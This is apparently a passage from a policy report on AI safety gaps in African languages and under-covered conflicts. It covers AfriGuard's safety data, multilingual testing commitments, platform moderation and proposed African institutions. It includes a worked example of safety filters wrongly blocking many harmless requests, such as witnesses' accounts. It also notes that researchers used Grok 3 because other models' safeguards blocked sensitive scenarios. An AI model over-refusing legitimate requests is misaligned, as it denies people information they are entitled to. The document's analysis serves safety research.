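Comparing only Ukraine and Burkina Faso is also not enough to show that news coverage causes a gap, because the two wars differ in many other ways. Adding Gaza and Myanmar would help, since Myanmar is under-covered but not African. The auditors should keep half the claims secret so that a company can't correct only the published ones and leave the underlying weakness in place.

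### What companies have promised to test

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in seven languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, but AI developers have promised to improve how they evaluate models across languages and cultures and how they measure real-world use of AI. India's technology minister announced these commitments at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories. Its list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include xAI, whose Grok models did worst on Kryshtal's test.

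The commitments are voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise on multilingual evaluation the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it. Its value to people in the Sahel will depend on whether companies test in their languages and whether the tests cover war.

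### Safety data and filters from native speakers

The strongest measured results for any remedy come from AfriGuard. Three native speakers labelled each of its prompts. Azime and colleagues used about 9,600 of them, in ten African languages, for training, and tested on scenarios the models had not seen. Their filters performed competitively with models up to 30 times larger, and their tool for recognising refusals did 43.9% better on average than existing ones. Further training on the data also substantially improved models' overall safety.

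This matters most for local developers who adapt free models, because small free models had by far the largest safety gaps in African languages. A working refusal detector would also help researchers, who would no longer have to search for English phrases to find refusals in Hausa answers.

The gains may be smaller in real use. Grok 3 wrote the scenarios, prompts and model answers for both the training and the test data, so the new models may partly have learned its style. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 partly because other models' safeguards sometimes blocked scenarios on sensitive subjects, which is a problem for anyone building a safety test about war. They also made a larger dataset with variants for 40 countries, but without human checking or translation. Nobody has tested the filters on requests about a particular war, or in Bambara, Mooré or Fulfulde.

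More filtering can also silence the people it should protect. Suppose people make 10,000 requests about the war in Mali, 100 of them harmful. A filter that catches 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the others would block 80 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests would be harmless. Cutting the error rate on harmless requests to 1% would still block 99 of them. Witnesses would be blocked more often than most people, because their requests often look harmful.

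According to research that Schroeder and colleagues cite, systems for detecting misinformation can burden some groups more than others and discount some groups' evidence. A filter trained on official statements might treat a villager's account of an army massacre as misinformation.

Developers can reduce this harm without giving up filters. They can test each filter on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same event, as AfriGuard does, and publish how often the filter allows the harmful requests and blocks the legitimate ones. A model can help with doubtful requests while adding a warning, and refuse outright only requests such as identifying people for attack.

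Governments at war may try to influence what a safety filter counts as harmful. Ethiopia's government already uses the language of fact-checking in its campaigns, and Burkina Faso's junta would probably classify most reporting on its army as disinformation. Native speakers can judge what a phrase means, but those living under a junta may not be free to label an army statement as false. Developers would need to protect reviewers' identities and include reviewers who have left the country.

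Better language skills also carry a risk. A model that understands Fulfulde can help a herder read a medical leaflet, but also help JNIM write recruitment messages or a security service search intercepted calls. Developers therefore have reason to repeat their safety tests whenever a model gets better at a language. The risk is a poor reason to leave the language out, because a propagandist can switch to French or hire a translator and the herder probably can't.

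### Local journalism that chatbots can find

Filters and tests can't supply facts that nobody has reported. To fill data voids, Schroeder and colleagues want donors and governments to support local reporters, vernacular media, community radio and fact-checkers. They also call for physical protection, laws that protect civic speech, and ways for media outlets to earn money without depending on political patrons.

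Chatbots rarely cited local organisations on African crises, so getting them to use the reporting is a separate problem. Publishers could put their work on ordinary web pages instead of in PDFs, add a short summary in English or French, and allow AI companies' search software to access their sites. The companies could have their chatbots search in French and Arabic even when the user writes in English.

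There is little evidence that these remedies change what chatbots say, and Full Fact's before-and-after test showed no clear gain. An African fact-checker could run a better test at little cost by choosing 40 of its articles, adding English summaries to a random half, and asking several chatbots about all 40 claims before and after the summaries are added. With so few articles, the test would detect only a large effect.

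More local sources can also mean more propaganda, so an AI company that gave every local outlet extra weight would help the juntas and the Russian network that pays for articles. Some local knowledge should stay off the web. A public list of the clinics that Sudanese volunteers keep open would help patients, but it could also help anyone who wanted to attack the clinics.

Online corrections also miss the many people who hear rumours on the radio or from neighbours, so Schroeder and colleagues recommend working with community radio stations. They cite one relevant experiment, in Kenya and Nigeria, where prompting people to think about accuracy made them less willing to share false claims about COVID-19. The experiment measured what people intended to share, not what they actually shared, and it didn't test claims about war.

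### Platforms, identity checks and regional monitoring

Schroeder and colleagues describe their plan as layered, covering data, models, AI agents, platforms, civic groups and regional bodies. They are most specific about the last three, and they report no trials of the plan.

One proposal is for platforms to look for coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. Accounts that post the same story within minutes of each other look suspicious whatever the story, so moderators don't have to rule on who committed a massacre. Platforms already hold most of the data this requires but have rarely made Africa a priority. The proposal would also give independent researchers access to that data. The method would suit the network of fake news sites about the DRC, but it would work less well against thousands of sincere Traoré fans who share the same video.

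Enforcement can also provoke a government to block the platform. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended accounts linked to the government, which then blocked Facebook. If a platform removed fake accounts run by Mali's junta, the junta could block it too, and the platform would lose its Malian users, including journalists.

Verifying that each account belongs to a real person would make large networks of fake accounts more expensive to run, but it could also endanger critics of a regime. Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that opponents of Egypt's government used accounts without personal details to avoid repression. They would therefore let people verify themselves and still post under a pseudonym, with strong legal protection against unmasking. In Mali, that protection would depend on a state that already monitors its people's phones.

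One proposal is for the African Union (AU), ECOWAS and the East African bloc IGAD to share warnings about new campaigns, especially around elections and ceasefire talks. The Sahel would be a difficult place to start because Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, and the AU suspended all three after their coups.

### Regional figures in threat reports

Anthropic and OpenAI could report misuse by region and coverage tier, using the detection rates described earlier. Outsiders could then test the claim that the companies catch less misuse in under-covered wars, which they can't do now. The companies also promised in New Delhi to study real-world use, and those studies could supply one missing number, the amount of ordinary use in each region. With that number, readers could tell a region with little misuse from one with few users.

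No company has tried this, so its effects are unknown. Detailed figures could show operators where detection is weak, which is another reason to group countries into broad regions. Publishing successful appeals next to bans would expose a company that improved its numbers by banning innocent people.

### African institutions

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, propose an African AI safety institute, early warning systems with benchmarks for at least 25 African languages, an annual African Union forum, human rights protections and public education about AI. They found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed, though the data ended in November 2023. Only Kenya had both a government framework and activity by government and non-government groups.

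The institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and bring African priorities to international discussions. It would also need enough computing power to evaluate the leading companies' models, but Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

No continental institute of this kind appears to exist yet. The closest is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, which has Canadian and British funding, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The university's partner, the Global Center on AI Governance, describes a multi-year grant, and its researcher Samuel Segun led the proposal. The Hub's remit includes peace and security, so it would be a suitable host for a matched audit. Foreign funding gives it some independence from African governments, but the end of USAID's media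 support shows how quickly such funding can end.

Other new bodies have broader aims. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). The same month, African and European organisations began a four-year research and advocacy project on AI governance (Whitehead, 2026, *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values*). Eswatini has a new standards centre meant to reduce dependence on foreign assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). A new AI institute at ACTS, a research centre in Nairobi, plans expert groups on risk and an annual safety conference (ScienceAfrica).

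Few of the countries at war have adopted a national AI strategy. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists the strategies adopted by April 2026, and the list includes only two of the nine sub-Saharan countries in Nemkova's sample, Ethiopia and Nigeria.

Researchers could reach the target of 25 languages without including Bambara, Mooré or Tigrinya, which limits the target's usefulness. The safety tests described earlier already cover about 15 African languages between them, so adding ten more would be enough.

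Segun and colleagues want the benchmarks to support an early warning system that would watch social media, messaging and radio for deepfakes and calls to violence. It could help peacebuilders respond before a rumour leads to killings. But a government could also use it to find dissidents, and the proposal mentions that Nigeria asked for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts. The operators should therefore be independent, monitor only public posts and report on campaigns instead of individuals.

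The AU forum has more official backing, since the AU's 2024 AI strategy calls for an annual safety conference and the AU has appointed advisers on AI, peace and security. Segun and colleagues would give the forum a mandate of at least ten years and have it publish an annual report on incidents. It would also bargain with technology companies for all 55 member states. A company that ignores Chad might listen to 55 countries. But those states include parties to several of these wars, and security agencies would also take part. The forum could reasonably set technical standards and negotiate access to data, but it shouldn't decide which accounts of a massacre are true.

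### What to do first

Testing every language would be expensive. AfriGuard has about 2,000 prompts per language and three safety labels for each, so 25 languages would need 150,000 labels, before anyone had checked a translation or a model's answer. A sensible order would be:

1. **War-related requests in English, French and Arabic.** Companies already test in these languages, and they probably reach most of the people in the Sahel and Sudan who use chatbots now. TukaBench's English results suggest that African subjects can weaken safeguards without any change of language.
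2. **The matched audit of Ukraine and Burkina Faso.** It would show whether there is a disparity in propaganda and how large it is, before anyone spends heavily on fixing it.
3. **Hausa, Amharic, Somali, Swahili and Oromo.** People speak them in areas with large conflicts, and all but Somali already have safety data that researchers could extend to war.
4. **Bambara, Mooré, Fulfulde, Tigrinya, Lingala and Sudanese Arabic.** About 300 prompts in each, written by native speakers, would be enough to start, which is 5,400 labels in total. The testers should check comprehension first, so that they don't mistake confusion for safety.

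The fourth group should move up if voice assistants become popular among people who don't read French. At every step, testers should begin with the small, cheap models, where they are likely to find the worst failures.
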